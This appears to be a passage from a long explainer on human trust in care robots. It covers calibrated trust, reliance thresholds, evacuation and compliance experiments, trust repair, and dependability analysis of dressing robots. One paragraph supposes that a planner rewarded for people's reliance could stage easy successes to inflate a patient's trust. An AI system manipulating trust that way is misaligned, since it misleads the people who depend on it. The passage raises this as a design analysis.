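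The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Baier's view that people who monitor and constrain others may rely on them but do not trust them. Constantly checking up on a friend can spoil the friendship, but reading a robot's fault log does not wrong the robot, so people can adjust their attitude toward it to fit the evidence as often as they like.

### When relying on the robot is right

Trust that follows the evidence in this way is called calibrated trust. To make it exact, let $p$ be the probability that the robot succeeds at a particular job in a particular situation, and let $t$ be the probability that a person would give it. Trust is calibrated when $t$ is close to $p$. Overtrust means that $t$ is higher than $p$, and undertrust means that it is lower. (This covers only the expectation in Lee and See's attitude and leaves out the feeling.)

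Lee and See add two requirements. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's capability changes. If a patient calls the robot "pretty good" on both a dry floor and a wet ramp, their trust has poor resolution. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular function at a particular time, such as the robot's braking today, or the robot in general. Experience alone may not teach people to trust a robot this way. A robot that succeeds on 95% of walks will complete ten in a row without a failure about 60% of the time, so many patients would see no failures.

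How high $p$ has to be depends on what is at stake. Let $c$ be the cost of doing without the robot and $L$ the loss if the robot fails, both in the same unit. Relying on the robot has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. Relying is right when this is less than $c$, which means

$$p > 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

Suppose a nurse would need 10 minutes to walk a frail patient to the bathroom, and the hospital considers a fall as bad as losing 5,000 minutes of nurse time. The reliability threshold for a robot doing this task is $1 - 10/5{,}000 = 0.998$, or no more than one failure in 500 walks. A robot that is 95% reliable is far below this threshold, because each walk saves 10 minutes but has an expected loss of 250. The same robot is reliable enough to carry linen. If that also saves 10 minutes, and a failed delivery takes 30 minutes to sort out, the threshold is only about 0.67 and the expected loss is 1.5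 minutes.

Measuring the harm of a broken hip in nurse minutes is crude, and a hospital might reasonably refuse to do it. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure. For a job that saves 10 minutes, a 95% reliable robot is worth relying on only if a failure does less than 200 minutes' worth of harm. The estimate of 5,000 could be almost 25 times too high and the robot still shouldn't steady the patient.

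The formula assumes that the nurse never fails. If the alternative succeeds with probability $q$, the threshold becomes $q - c/L$. This matters for the patient at three in the morning, who has no nurse. If she would otherwise walk alone, with a 90% chance of arriving safely and no cost in nurse time, then $q = 0.9$, $c = 0$ and the threshold is 0.9. She should take the 95% reliable robot, although it is exactly as dangerous as before. Short staffing has made it the best option available, and she is still right to be afraid of it. (If she can safely wait for a nurse, the calculation changes again.)

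Overtrust and undertrust lead to a wrong decision only when the threshold lies between $t$ and $p$. A porter who believes the 95% reliable robot is 99% reliable will let it carry linen, but would do the same knowing its true reliability. A nurse who believes it is 99.9% reliable will let it steady the frail patient, which is misuse. If she believed a 99.9% reliable robot was only 95% reliable, she would refuse its help, which is disuse.

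People seldom calculate like this. Lee and See accept that expected values are useful for judging how much trust is appropriate, but doubt that they describe how trust develops. People also rely on reputation, what kind of thing they think the machine is, and their feelings. In Lee and See's model, feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings.

### Why measures of trust disagree

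Researchers measure trust with questionnaires, by observing behaviour or by recording signals from the body. The three methods would give different results for the patient at three in the morning. On a questionnaire, she would report very little trust. Her behaviour would look like complete trust, because she held the rail all the way to the bathroom. A skin sensor would show that she was sweating, and researchers would have to work out whether the cause was the robot, her hip or the emergency down the hall.

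Questionnaires come closest to measuring an attitude, but they don't all measure the same one. Some measure a general tendency to trust, which can be a poor predictor of how someone will handle a particular machine. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a scale for complacency about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, so using the scale to identify careless operators would have picked out the wrong people.

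Timing is another problem. In *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) object that people fill in most questionnaires after the task, too late for a robot to use the answers. Someone who has just arrived safely may also remember the walk as less frightening than it was.

Behaviour can be observed immediately, but it measures reliance rather than trust. Lee and See cite research by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones but were more likely to reject the automated aids' help. Even when people choose freely, researchers can learn little from a single decision. If a porter weighs the costs as in the example, letting the robot carry linen shows only that his $t$ is above roughly 0.67. To find out more, researchers would have to vary the stakes and see at what point he takes over. They would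 also have to offer a real alternative, which the patient didn't have.

Physiological signals include skin conductance, which rises when people sweat, and eye movements. A robot could read them continuously without interrupting anyone. *Building Trust in the Age of Human-Machine Interaction* (Kapoor, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article, favours such sensors but lists serious obstacles. The signals are noisy and depend on the context, and each person has a different baseline that may take repeated sessions to establish. Trust is also hard to separate from stress or engagement. These problems are likely to be worse in a hospital, where people are in pain and often on medication.

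People can rely heavily on a robot they trust little, so a study that reports a single "trust score" should specify whether it measured trust or reliance. A hospital deciding whether to keep its robot would do best to measure both, and to ask patients what alternatives they had to using it.

### The robot's estimate of the person

The human partner can also be unreliable. Alhaji and colleagues imagine a robot arm that loosens the screws of an electric car battery after a person has put the battery in place. If the battery is the wrong way round, the screwdriver could hit its modules. Checking every human action will make the robot slow, but checking none will make it dangerous. They therefore want the robot to estimate how far it can rely on its partner, using cues such as whether the person is paying attention and following the safety requirements. When the estimate is low, the robot would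 move more slowly or with less force.

They add that a person's high trust in the robot should often lower the robot's estimate of the person, because people who rely too much on the robot may take risks. Their paper is a proposal that describes a planned mixed-reality experiment and has no results.

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that tested mathematical models of trust between people and robots. In the review, "artificial trust" means a robot's estimate of whether it can count on someone, and "natural trust" means its estimate of how much that person trusts it. In one example, a robot helping someone set the table learns that the person often drops dishes, so it offers to carry the dishes and suggests that the person fetch the cutlery.

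The simplest way to model such an estimate is to count. If a patient has followed $k$ of the robot's $n$ prompts, the robot can put the probability that she will follow the next one at

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

The estimate starts at one half, before any evidence, and moves towards the observed rate. After three of four prompts have been followed, it is about 0.67. More elaborate models link the estimate to other variables, such as task difficulty.

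Bersani and colleagues use a probability too, but the modeller sets it beforehand. When a standing patient in their model receives the command to go, she starts walking with probability $p_{do}$ and otherwise refuses. The value of $p_{do}$ depends on whether the modeller has described her as dutiful, obedient or disobedient. They leave the robot's trust in people as an open problem, and ask whether Lee and See's definition is broad enough to cover it.

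The reliance threshold also applies when the robot relies on the person. Before the dressing robot pulls the sleeve, it can assume that the person's thumb is clear of the cuff or pause to check. If a check takes three seconds and a wrenched thumb is as bad as an hour's delay, the robot should skip the check only if the probability that the thumb is clear exceeds 0.999. By the counting formula, reaching that probability would take well over three years of trouble-free mornings. The robot should therefore check every time, however reliable the person has been.

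A single probability also doesn't show why someone might not do their part. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the person who drops dishes lacks ability, while a patient who ignores the command to go may be able to walk but unwilling. Her hip may also hurt, in which case "disobedient" is the wrong word. Alhaji and colleagues insist that they aim to allow for human error, not to judge anyone. A robot that records only that she refused can't tell whether to offer her a chair, explain where they are going or call a nurse.

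## Why people trust robots too much or too little

In some experiments, people followed a robot that had just failed in front of them, while in others many were unwilling to use a robot again after one mistake. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology published both results within about a year of each other. Part of the difference probably comes from what people stood to lose and how easily they could do without the robot.

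### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette and his colleagues at Georgia Tech asked volunteers to follow a robot to a conference room while a hidden researcher controlled it. In the main experiment, the robot guided half of the volunteers badly. Then an alarm sounded and artificial smoke appeared. The robot, with a lit sign reading "EMERGENCY GUIDE ROBOT", directed people to an exit at the back of the building, although they could see a doorway with ordinary exit signs. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 volunteers followed the robot, including those it had guided badly.

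The sample was small, but all 26 people followed the robot. If fewer than 89% of people would follow it in these conditions, that result would occur less than one time in twenty. For the 13 who had just seen the robot guide badly, the same calculation gives 79%.

The researchers then tried other kinds of failure in smaller exploratory trials. According to Robinette's count in R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016), 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, two waited beside it for more instructions and three left through the marked exit. Subtracting the main experiment leaves 16 people, 11 of whom followed the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that people were persuaded not to follow only when the robot made mistakes during the emergency itself. Even then, some headed for a dark room blocked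 by furniture.

When researchers asked people why they had ignored an exit they knew about, several mentioned the robot's lit sign, which made the robot look official. The Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot became an "authority figure" under time pressure. The researchers also considered that participants may have guessed they were in no danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the experiment. Many were young university students, who may trust technology more than most people do.

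These explanations matter because following the robot shows only that a person thought it likely enough to lead them out to be worth following. People who believed the fire was real should have needed high confidence in the robot, since they could leave safely the way they had come in. Those who suspected a drill had little to lose from a wrong turn, so following could make sense even if they had little confidence in it. Compliance alone therefore doesn't show how many of the 26 people overtrusted the robot.

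A larger experiment found nearly the same rate of compliance. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023), researchers set off a smoke alarm without warning during a study with a robot, which then offered to lead participants to a farther, less familiar exit. The researchers tested 112 people, alone or in groups, and report that 95.28% followed the robot. (That percentage matches 101 of 106 people, so it probably excludes six.) Following was not obviously a mistake this time, since the robot might have had information that the nearer exit was blocked.

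Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, warns that researchers can't assume laboratory findings will hold in a real emergency, where people are often tense, confused and easily led. Near-total obedience to robots is not universal. In a simulated evacuation by Boukas and colleagues, which Wagner also mentions, only about 12% of evacuees followed a physical robot, perhaps because they could follow other people in the crowd instead.

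### Orange juice in a plant pot

For *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) invited 40 people to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research. A companion robot there behaved either correctly or erratically, then made strange requests. It asked people, for example, to water a plant with orange juice, to put letters that nobody had opened in the bin and to unlock a laptop with its password, according to the university's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*.

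People who met the faulty robot rated it as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its faults made no substantial difference to whether they did what it asked. The university puts compliance at 89.4%. No whole number of people out of 40 gives that percentage, so it may be an average over several requests. Fewer people agreed to pour the orange juice (27 of the 40). Salem and colleagues also found that people's willingness depended on whether they could undo the result, as they could by taking letters back out of a bin but not after pouring juice into soil.

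The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect of the faults. If 19 of 20 people had obeyed the reliable robot and 15 of 20 the faulty one, a standard significance test would give a probability of about 0.18 for a gap at least that large arising by chance, well above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The participants were also guests in a research house and may have assumed that somebody had a reason for the requests. The University of Hertfordshire concluded that the vast majority of people "will blindly follow" a robot. This goes further than the evidence, because a participant could think the robot was broken but still pour the juice, expecting no harm.

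People are less willing to do what a robot asks when it arrives uninvited. Serena Booth stationed a robot called Gaia outside a Harvard student residence with keycard entry and had it ask people to let it in. *automaton we trust*, an account from Harvard's engineering school, reports that individuals admitted the robot in 19% of trials and groups in 71%. When Gaia asked individuals to let it out instead, 40% did, but the difference from 19% was not statistically significant.

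The same robot made the same request of individuals and groups, so its performance can't explain why they responded differently. People may feel safer with company, as Booth suggests. A group may also need only one helpful member to open the door. If each person independently had a 19% chance of helping, at least one member of a group of six would help about 72% of the time. The result for smaller groups would need another explanation. Either way, letting the robot in is weak evidence of trust, because any security risk falls mostly on the residents rather than the person at the door.

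### One mistake in a maze

People behave quite differently when they can easily turn a robot down. For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), Robinette, Howard and Wagner recruited 106 people for one online experiment and 129 for another through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants had to escape two virtual office-like mazes, and decided before each one whether to use a robot guide. One experiment offered a cash bonus for a quick exit. In the other, participants had to get out within a set time to survive in the simulation.

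The efficient robot could find the exit in 30 seconds, the circuitous one took 90 seconds, and the incorrect one stopped in a corner with no exit. Self-reported trust fell by 53% when the robot performed badly. Reported trust also correlated strongly with choosing to use the robot ($\phi = 0.745$). If half the participants had reported trusting the robot and half had chosen it, a correlation that strong would mean that trust and choice matched for about 87% of people.

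Some of that agreement may come from the questionnaire. Participants reported their trust only after they had chosen and completed the maze, so they may have adjusted their answers to match their choices. The second survey also came after a second maze in which a bad robot had failed again. However, the researchers did let people answer that trust had played no part in their decision, which a yes-or-no question would have missed.

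Participants who abandoned a bad robot made the right decision, because each robot performed the same in both mazes. They didn't know that it would, but their choice still shouldn't be called undertrust. To find undertrust, researchers would need a good robot that made a chance mistake and then worked well for participants who used it again.

Several differences could explain why bad guidance affected people's decisions in the maze experiment but not in the smoke experiment. In the maze experiment, people decided in advance, with no robot in front of them and no researcher in the building. The mistake and the later decision also involved the same job. In the smoke experiment, the robot had failed on a walk to a conference room, so participants might have thought that a machine labelled as an emergency guide would do better in an emergency. They could have thought this, perhaps unwisely, even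 if they had noticed the earlier mistake.

Some mistakes also go unnoticed. Robinette and colleagues rejected four kinds of failure after pilot tests, mostly because people took too long to recognise them. When a robot searched everywhere except where the exit was, some participants followed it for more than 15 minutes. Others didn't understand that a robot was repeatedly hitting a wall. In pilot runs for a later simulated evacuation, a robot led people in a figure of eight around office cubicles, and only 64% rated its performance as bad.

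The 53% fall is therefore a response to failures that the researchers chose partly because people could see them. Failures in care may be much harder to spot. A patient who has never walked the route can't recognize a detour, and worn brakes look like good ones until the robot has to stop. If a robot that helps someone dress pulls slightly too hard every morning, they might blame the ache on a stiff shoulder.

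### What the pooled studies can show

Pooling studies should reduce the influence of any one unusual setting or group of participants. In their 2011 meta-analysis, Hancock and colleagues sorted 33 possible influences on trust into three groups: human factors (people's abilities and characteristics), robot factors (performance and attributes such as appearance), and environmental factors (the team and the task). According to Robinette and colleagues, the meta-analysis found 11 relevant articles, and the robot's performance had the strongest association with trust ($r = 0.34$).

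A correlation of 0.34 is moderate. Squaring it gives about 0.12, so differences in performance go with roughly 12% of the variation in trust in a simple linear model. The other 88% covers everything else, including the person, the setting and errors in measurement. A manufacturer that improves its robot can therefore expect trust to rise on average, but shouldn't expect a particular patient's trust to follow the improvement closely. (If the robot doesn't fail in front of that patient, they may never learn that it has improved.)

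Pooling results is also difficult because researchers don't all measure the same thing. De Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI*, reviewed 34 articles and found that ten did not define trust. Nine used questions the researchers had written for their own study, and only seven used a validated scale. De Souza and colleagues think this lack of clarity helps explain contradictory findings. For instance, an average of compliance in the smoke experiment and questionnaire scores in the maze experiment would not describe either result.

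A low trust score can also be hard to interpret. In *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust*, Tielman, Bailey and colleagues (2026) distinguish distrust from the absence of trust. Someone who distrusts a robot believes it may not act in their interest, whereas someone without trust may not know what to think. A new patient and a patient the robot has bumped into could both give it two out of ten. The new patient might need an introduction, but the hospital needs to find out why the robot bumped into the other.

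### How trust changes with experience

People form an opinion of a robot before it has done anything for them. They tend to overestimate what a social robot can do, and then lose trust when it does less than they expected. Their expectations can also come from other people. Tielman and colleagues note that reputation matters especially when someone has no direct experience.

"Swift trust" is the trust that members of a temporary team place in each other before they have had time to earn it. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) applies the idea to robots that might join emergency workers at a disaster. The patient in the hospital mission has less training than a rescue worker and only a minute or so to decide whether to follow the robot.

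How a patient's trust develops depends partly on when the robot makes its first mistake. Suppose the robot fails exactly once in ten walks, and the patient estimates its reliability as $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ successes in $n$ walks.

| When the robot fails | Estimate just before | Estimate just after | Estimate after ten walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the first walk | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| On the tenth walk | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

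By this formula, an early failure lowers trust more at the time but has no lasting effect. That holds only if the patient keeps walking with the robot. If she refuses any robot that she thinks is less than 50% reliable, she stops after the first failure and never sees the nine good walks. Undertrust can therefore sustain itself. Overtrust is easier to correct, at least when failures are common and mild, because a person who keeps using a bad robot keeps seeing it fail.

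People do not treat all failures alike, as the formula does. *The impact of peoples personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* describes an experiment in which people followed a domestic robot through an interactive storyboard. The robot performed tasks correctly or made "small" or "big" errors, and bigger errors were associated with a greater loss of trust. The participants had nothing at stake because they were judging a story. Still, counting a spilled drink and a twisted wrist equally would be a poor way to decide whether to let a robot help someone dress.

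A robot can also try to regain trust after a mistake. In a simulated office evacuation with 319 participants, the Georgia Tech group had a robot apologise, promise to do better or give people further reasons to trust it. Each approach could work if the robot used it when asking people to trust it again, but none worked immediately after the mistake. One possible reason is that people have nothing to decide right after a wrong turn, and may have forgotten or discounted the apology by the time they have to choose whether to follow the robot.

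The best way to repair trust may also depend on why people think the robot failed. An apology can repair trust when they blame a lack of competence, but denying intent has worked better when they suspect the robot acted on purpose. Designing a hospital robot to deny intent seems risky, since the patient can't check whether the denial is true.

An apology doesn't fix the fault that caused a robot's error. If a robot takes a wrong turn because its map is out of date, a well-timed apology raises the patient's trust without making the robot more reliable. A promise to do better is false unless someone corrects the map, and if the robot fails again, the patient also has evidence that its promises are worthless. An apology without a repair can therefore produce overtrust, even though researchers would record it as successful trust repair.

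Giving reasons is better when the reasons are true and relevant. A robot that says "I have a new map, and a nurse checked the route this morning" gives evidence that the next walk will go better. Sometimes an honest message should lower trust. Robinette told R&D World that robots "need to be able to tell people when they should not be trusted", which requires them to recognise their own errors.

### Planning with the person's beliefs in mind

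A robot could also take people's trust into account when choosing its next action. Some planning programs treat trust as a hidden variable, which the robot can't observe but can estimate from what the person does. For example, if a patient keeps stopping to check the signs on the wall, the program would lower its estimate of her trust and might choose a simpler route.

Designers could easily give such a program the wrong goal. If they reward it whenever people rely on the robot, the program could learn to perform easy jobs in front of a patient until she trusts the robot with a hard one. That would raise her trust without calibrating it, because she would not have seen the robot succeed at the hard job.

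Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020), in *Getting to Know One Another*, describe a planner based on a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical framework for making decisions when some relevant facts are hidden. Here, the hidden facts are what the person wants, what they can do and what they believe the robot can do.

The planner represents these beliefs about ability as counts of successes and failures. If the counts for lifting a jar are nine successes and one failure, the person expects the robot to succeed with probability $t = 9/10$. Each attempt the person sees adds one to the success or failure count. When both counts start at one, this is the same counting formula as before.

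The robot earns points for helping with the task, plus a calibration reward at every step. If $p$ is the true probability that the robot succeeds, the reward depends on

$$\min(t,p) + \min(1-t,\,1-p) = 1 - |t-p|.$$

The score is highest when $t = p$, and it falls whether the person trusts the robot too much or too little. If the robot can lift the jar only 10% of the time, the person's estimate of 0.9 gives a score of 0.2. The robot can correct this estimate by deliberately showing its inability, perhaps by reaching for the jar and pretending to fail to lift it. After three such displays, the counts are nine successes and four failures, so $t$ has fallen to about 0.69 and the score has doubled to about 0.41. A planner designed only to raise trust would not choose these displays, because they lower it.

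Lee and colleagues tested their planner in simulations and with 28 people, who did a shopping task with a real robot. Only the person knew the shopping list, and they had no direct way to communicate it to the robot. Neither partner could pick up every item. The new planner earned higher task rewards than a standard one that did not model ability. The researchers also found signs that people trusted the robot more, although greater trust is an improvement only if it is warranted. Because they had built the two partners' abilities into the task, they could check people's beliefs about those abilities, and they report that the beliefs became more accurate.

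The method has two important limits in healthcare. First, the robot must already know its own $p$. Researchers can control this in a shopping experiment by choosing which items the robot is unable to lift, but they can't choose how often a learned policy will catch a thumb in a cuff. Second, the planner assumes that people update their beliefs by the rules of probability. Lee and See's account of feelings and trust gives good reason to doubt this.

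The score can also be misleading when the stakes are high. A nurse who believes that a 95% reliable robot is 99.9% reliable scores 0.951 out of 1, which looks excellent. But she will let the robot steady a frail patient, a job that required 99.8% reliability in the previous section's example. A calibration reward for a hospital would have to weight errors by the harm they could cause, so that a small overestimate near the threshold is penalised more than a large one about carrying linen.

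### On a ward and at home

Hardly any of these experiments involved the people who would depend on a care robot. The evidence comes mainly from online workers, university students and visitors to a research house. Beer, Prakash and colleagues came closer by asking older Americans about a mobile robot with an arm before and after they watched it demonstrate three tasks by itself, including delivering medication. But the study was about acceptance, and an older person might accept a robot in the house without trusting it to hand over the right pills.

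Training differs between healthcare and the home. Nurses could see an escort robot's failures first-hand before they rely on it, as Wood recommends for handlers, but newly arrived patients could not. Home users have more time to learn, but they may have only the manufacturer to learn from, and sales demonstrations show the robot succeeding. The buyer of a dressing robot would learn more from watching it stop when a dummy's thumb gets caught than from watching it dress the dummy ten times without a problem.

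Supervision also differs between hospital and home. On a ward, a passing nurse might notice that the robot has taken a patient the wrong way. At home there may be nobody else to notice, and if the Hertfordshire result holds, the person may comply despite the robot's faults. But other people aren't always a safeguard. The groups at Harvard let the robot in far more often than individuals did, and a patient and a nurse may likewise each take the other's calm as a sign that everything is fine. Hospitals could reduce this risk by making one named person responsible for watching each robot.

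People who live with a robot for a long time will notice if it fails once a week, but they learn much less about its risk of rare, serious failures. A robot that injures someone once in 1,000 mornings has about a 69% chance of getting through a year without doing so, and one that is ten times safer has about a 96% chance. A trouble-free year is therefore only about 1.4 times as likely with the safer robot, so after such a year the owner has learned very little about which of the two they have. They may still have become much more comfortable with it.

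Finally, the person who decides to rely on the robot may not be the person who gets hurt. Suppose a nurse knows that the robot is 95% reliable. Letting it walk the patient saves her 10 minutes, and if the patient falls, she loses an hour to paperwork. Counting only her own time, she relies on the robot because it needs to be just 83% reliable. To be worth the risk to the patient, it would need to be 99.8% reliable. Her decision is wrong even though she judges the robot's reliability correctly, so better information about the robot would not change it. The hospital would have to forbid the robot from steadying frail patients, or give her the 10 minutes to do it herself. At home, someone who chooses a dressing robot for themselves gets the convenience and bears the risk of injury, but when a busy relative buys it to save a visit every morning, the risk falls on someone else.

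## Dependability and how it is shown

Someone who buys a dressing robot for a parent would learn little about the risk of rare injuries from a year without one. The people who build and test the robot have to provide better evidence that it is dependable. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as "the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted". Its second definition, which is easier to check, is that a dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. Somebody still has to decide what is acceptable for each job, such as carrying linen or steadying a frail patient.

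Dependability has five attributes. Availability means that the robot is ready for use, so a dressing robot should be charged and working when it is needed. Reliability means that it keeps working throughout a task, so once it has started on the first sleeve, it finishes the second. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for people and their surroundings. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered the system, for example by installing an update meant for another model. Maintainability is how easily the robot can be repaired and modified.

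### How a snag becomes an injury

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is an incorrect state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a failure occurs when the system no longer delivers its service correctly.

In the cardigan example, the cuff might catch on the person's thumb. The snag is a fault from outside the robot, and it can do harm only because there is already a fault inside, the designers' assumption that the cuff always moves up the arm with the gripper. That assumption lies dormant when the sleeve slides freely. This time the gripper moves ten centimetres and the cuff stays where it is, which produces an error in the software, a wrong estimate of where the arm sits in the sleeve. Nobody is hurt yet, and many errors never get any further. But then the controller pulls towards the shoulder to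 bring the cuff round an elbow it hasn't reached, and the failure occurs when the force on the thumb becomes excessive.

Engineers can prevent the fault by requiring wide cuffs, or tolerate it by adding a force limit that stops the pull. They can also find and remove the bad assumption during testing, or forecast how often snags will happen and how much harm they will do. Prevention and tolerance make the robot more dependable, while removal and forecasting also give other people a reason to believe that it is.

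A robot can follow its specification perfectly and still fail, because the specification may be wrong. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that pulls a jacket sleeve up a seated person's arm. It treats forces up to 15 newtons as normal, 15 to 35 as a possible snag, and anything above 35 (roughly the weight of a 3.6-kilogram bag) as hazardous. To help set these limits, an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve over the arms of seven healthy volunteers, who held their arms in positions common after a stroke. A force that is comfortable for a healthy person could injure a stiff shoulder, and the researchers expect to adjust the limits for older people and stroke patients.

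### When stopping is the wrong answer

Having a robot stop whenever it is uncertain makes it safer but less available. For example, a dressing robot that stops at every wrinkle in the clothing leaves its user half dressed.

*Towards Adaptive Planning of Assistive-care Robot Tasks* (Hamilton, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2022) simulates a robot that patrols a five-room home to check on a frail person. The robot stays still if its estimated chance of completing the next move falls below 90%, and the mission fails if it stays still for ten steps in a row. It can ask the person to move out of the way. When the simulated person moved only on request, the robot completed 99.8% of 25,000 missions, but it succeeded in only 3% of those where it had to make five requests. In those missions, the person was standing in the middle of the home and could have gone in any of several directions, so the robot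 kept waiting. When the researchers made the person somewhat less predictable, success in the five-request missions rose to 83%, because the person was more likely to wander off.

Lowering the 90% threshold would get the robot moving again, but its moves would be riskier. No setting is best for both safety and availability, so the designers have to choose how much of one to give up for the other.

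Stopping can also be dangerous. Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot*, point out that safety rules often recommend emergency stops to prevent collisions, but that stopping could hurt someone whom the robot is dressing or helping to balance. Rafiq and colleagues built a robot with a better option. When the force passes 35 newtons, it pauses and asks the person to choose between helping, letting it try again and giving up. If the person chooses to help, the arm goes slack enough for them to free the cloth by hand. In the version the team tested, though, the person had to type the answer, which is hard to do with one arm in a sleeve.

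### Listing what could go wrong

Engineers usually begin with a hazard analysis, a systematic list of what could go wrong and how badly. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues used two methods for a two-armed dressing robot. They looked for the robot's errors by drawing its behaviour as a flowchart and applying five guide words to each step: omission, commission, early, late and value. For the step "let go of the sleeve", an engineer would ask what happens if the robot doesn't let go, lets go when it shouldn't, does it too early or too late, or releases the wrong part. They looked for the person's errors with systems-theoretic process analysis, a method for finding dangerous interactions that can occur even when every component works properly.

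Researchers found 105 hazards from robot errors and 41 from user errors. The high and medium risks involving the user included loss of balance, entanglement in the garment, sudden movements and a second person getting in the way. The researchers also counted "annoyance" as a hazard, because repeated delays and false alarms could reduce the user's trust in the robot.

The list of hazards is long but may not be complete. The analysis barely covered harm to pets or relatives near the robot, and it dealt poorly with the timing of joint actions and with effects that build up over months. Delgado Bellamy and colleagues suggest adding the guide word "periodically", which might prompt a clinician to ask whether frequent help will make someone more dependent on that help. Their scale rates severity, from annoyance to sprains and incapacity, but estimating how often each hazard will occur requires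 running the robot.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the robot injures someone with probability $f$ on each assist, independently of all the others. The probability of getting through $n$ assists without an injury is $(1-f)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $f$ is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-f)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad f \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

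After 300 assists without an injury, the injury rate could still be as high as 1%. To claim fewer than one injury in 10,000 assists, a manufacturer needs about 30,000 in a row without an injury. One robot dressing one person every morning would take 82 years to reach that number, and 100 robots would take about ten months. If one person is injured along the way, the manufacturer needs about 47,000 assists in total, with no second injury.

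Even these figures are optimistic, because assists are not really independent. Dressing one flexible person in the same loose cardigan on three hundred mornings shows little about how well the robot would dress someone with a frozen shoulder. The manufacturer would need to test the robot with many different people, garments and homes, but it can't ethically put frail people at risk just to reach the required number of trials. Mathematical models are attractive mainly because they can cover dangerous situations without anyone having to create them.

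### A dressing model that updates itself

Rafiq, who works at Manchester, also led the work on such a model, with colleagues from York and Sheffield. *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues, 2025) describes a software layer above the force limits that estimates how the whole task is likely to go.

The researchers first divide dressing into ten states, including "dressing", "potential snag", "undetected escalation", "snag mitigated", "task aborted" and "dressing complete". They link the states in a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. Because the probabilities aren't known in advance, the researchers leave them as variables, including the chance of detecting a snag, the chance that the robot frees the sleeve by itself, and the chance that the person's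 help fails.

Next come the requirements, which the researchers take from the hazard analysis. The robot should abort no more than 10% of attempts and complete at least 90%. It should also finish within the planned time in at least 95% of cases, keep the expected cost of undetected snags under a limit and recover from as many snags as possible. A model checker, a program that works through every possible path in a model, then turns most of these requirements into formulas containing the letters. (Statistical model checking, which the Milan group uses for its hospital mission, runs many random simulations instead.)

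All of that happens before the robot touches anyone. While it is in use, the software updates the probabilities with what the robot observes:

$$\hat p = \frac{c}{c+k}\,p_0 + \frac{k}{c+k}\,\bar x.$$

Here $p_0$ is the designers' initial guess, $c$ is the number of observations the guess counts as, and $k$ is the number of real observations so far. The last term, $\bar x$, is the fraction of those real observations in which the event happened, with recent ones weighted more heavily.

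For example, suppose the software first guesses that the sleeve snags on 10% of mornings, and gives that guess the weight of ten mornings. Over the next ten mornings, the sleeve snags three times. If every morning counts equally, the new estimate is 20%. If each morning instead counts 1.2 times as much as the one before, the estimate is 30% when the snags came on the last three mornings and only 12% when they came on the first three. The software can therefore pick up a change such as a stiffening shoulder.

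Finally, the software puts the new numbers into the formulas. The paper's formulas are long, but a stripped-down one shows the idea. Let $s$ be the probability of a snag, $h$ the probability that the person's help fails and $a$ the probability that the robot succeeds by itself. If the robot asks the person for help with 65% of snags, a value the researchers use in part of their analysis, then the probability of aborting is

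$$s\,[\,0.65h + 0.35(1-a)\,].$$

With $h = 0.3$ and $a = 0.5$, this comes to 4.4% when $s$ is 12% and 11.1% when $s$ is 30%. The second figure is above the 10% limit, so the robot would slow down and pull more gently, or stop. The check is simple arithmetic, so the robot can do it while it is dressing someone.

The researchers evaluated the framework by calculation, varying the probabilities and charting the results, without human participants or a physical robot. The results suggest that when a robot has two ways of resolving a snag, a strong one can make up for a weak one, and that the risk of an undetected snag depends heavily, as expected, on how well the robot detects them. The physical trials tested only the force limits and the responses to pain, not this layer.

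Some details would need attention before anyone relied on it. One chart marks a probability of undetected escalation below 50% as safe, but another shows the alarm being raised when the expected penalty reaches 0.3, which corresponds to a probability of 3% at the penalty the researchers set. Their printed formula for this risk also goes down when the chance of missing an escalation goes up, contrary to their explanation. That may be only a misprint, but a robot that used the formula as printed would calculate a lower risk when the actual risk was higher, and a proof based on that formula would not reveal the mistake.

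Favouring recent mornings also has a drawback, because rare events soon count for little. In the example, about two-thirds of the weight would eventually fall on the last six mornings. The software can track a common nuisance such as snagging, but it can't support a claim of one injury in 10,000 assists.

### Checking proof against people

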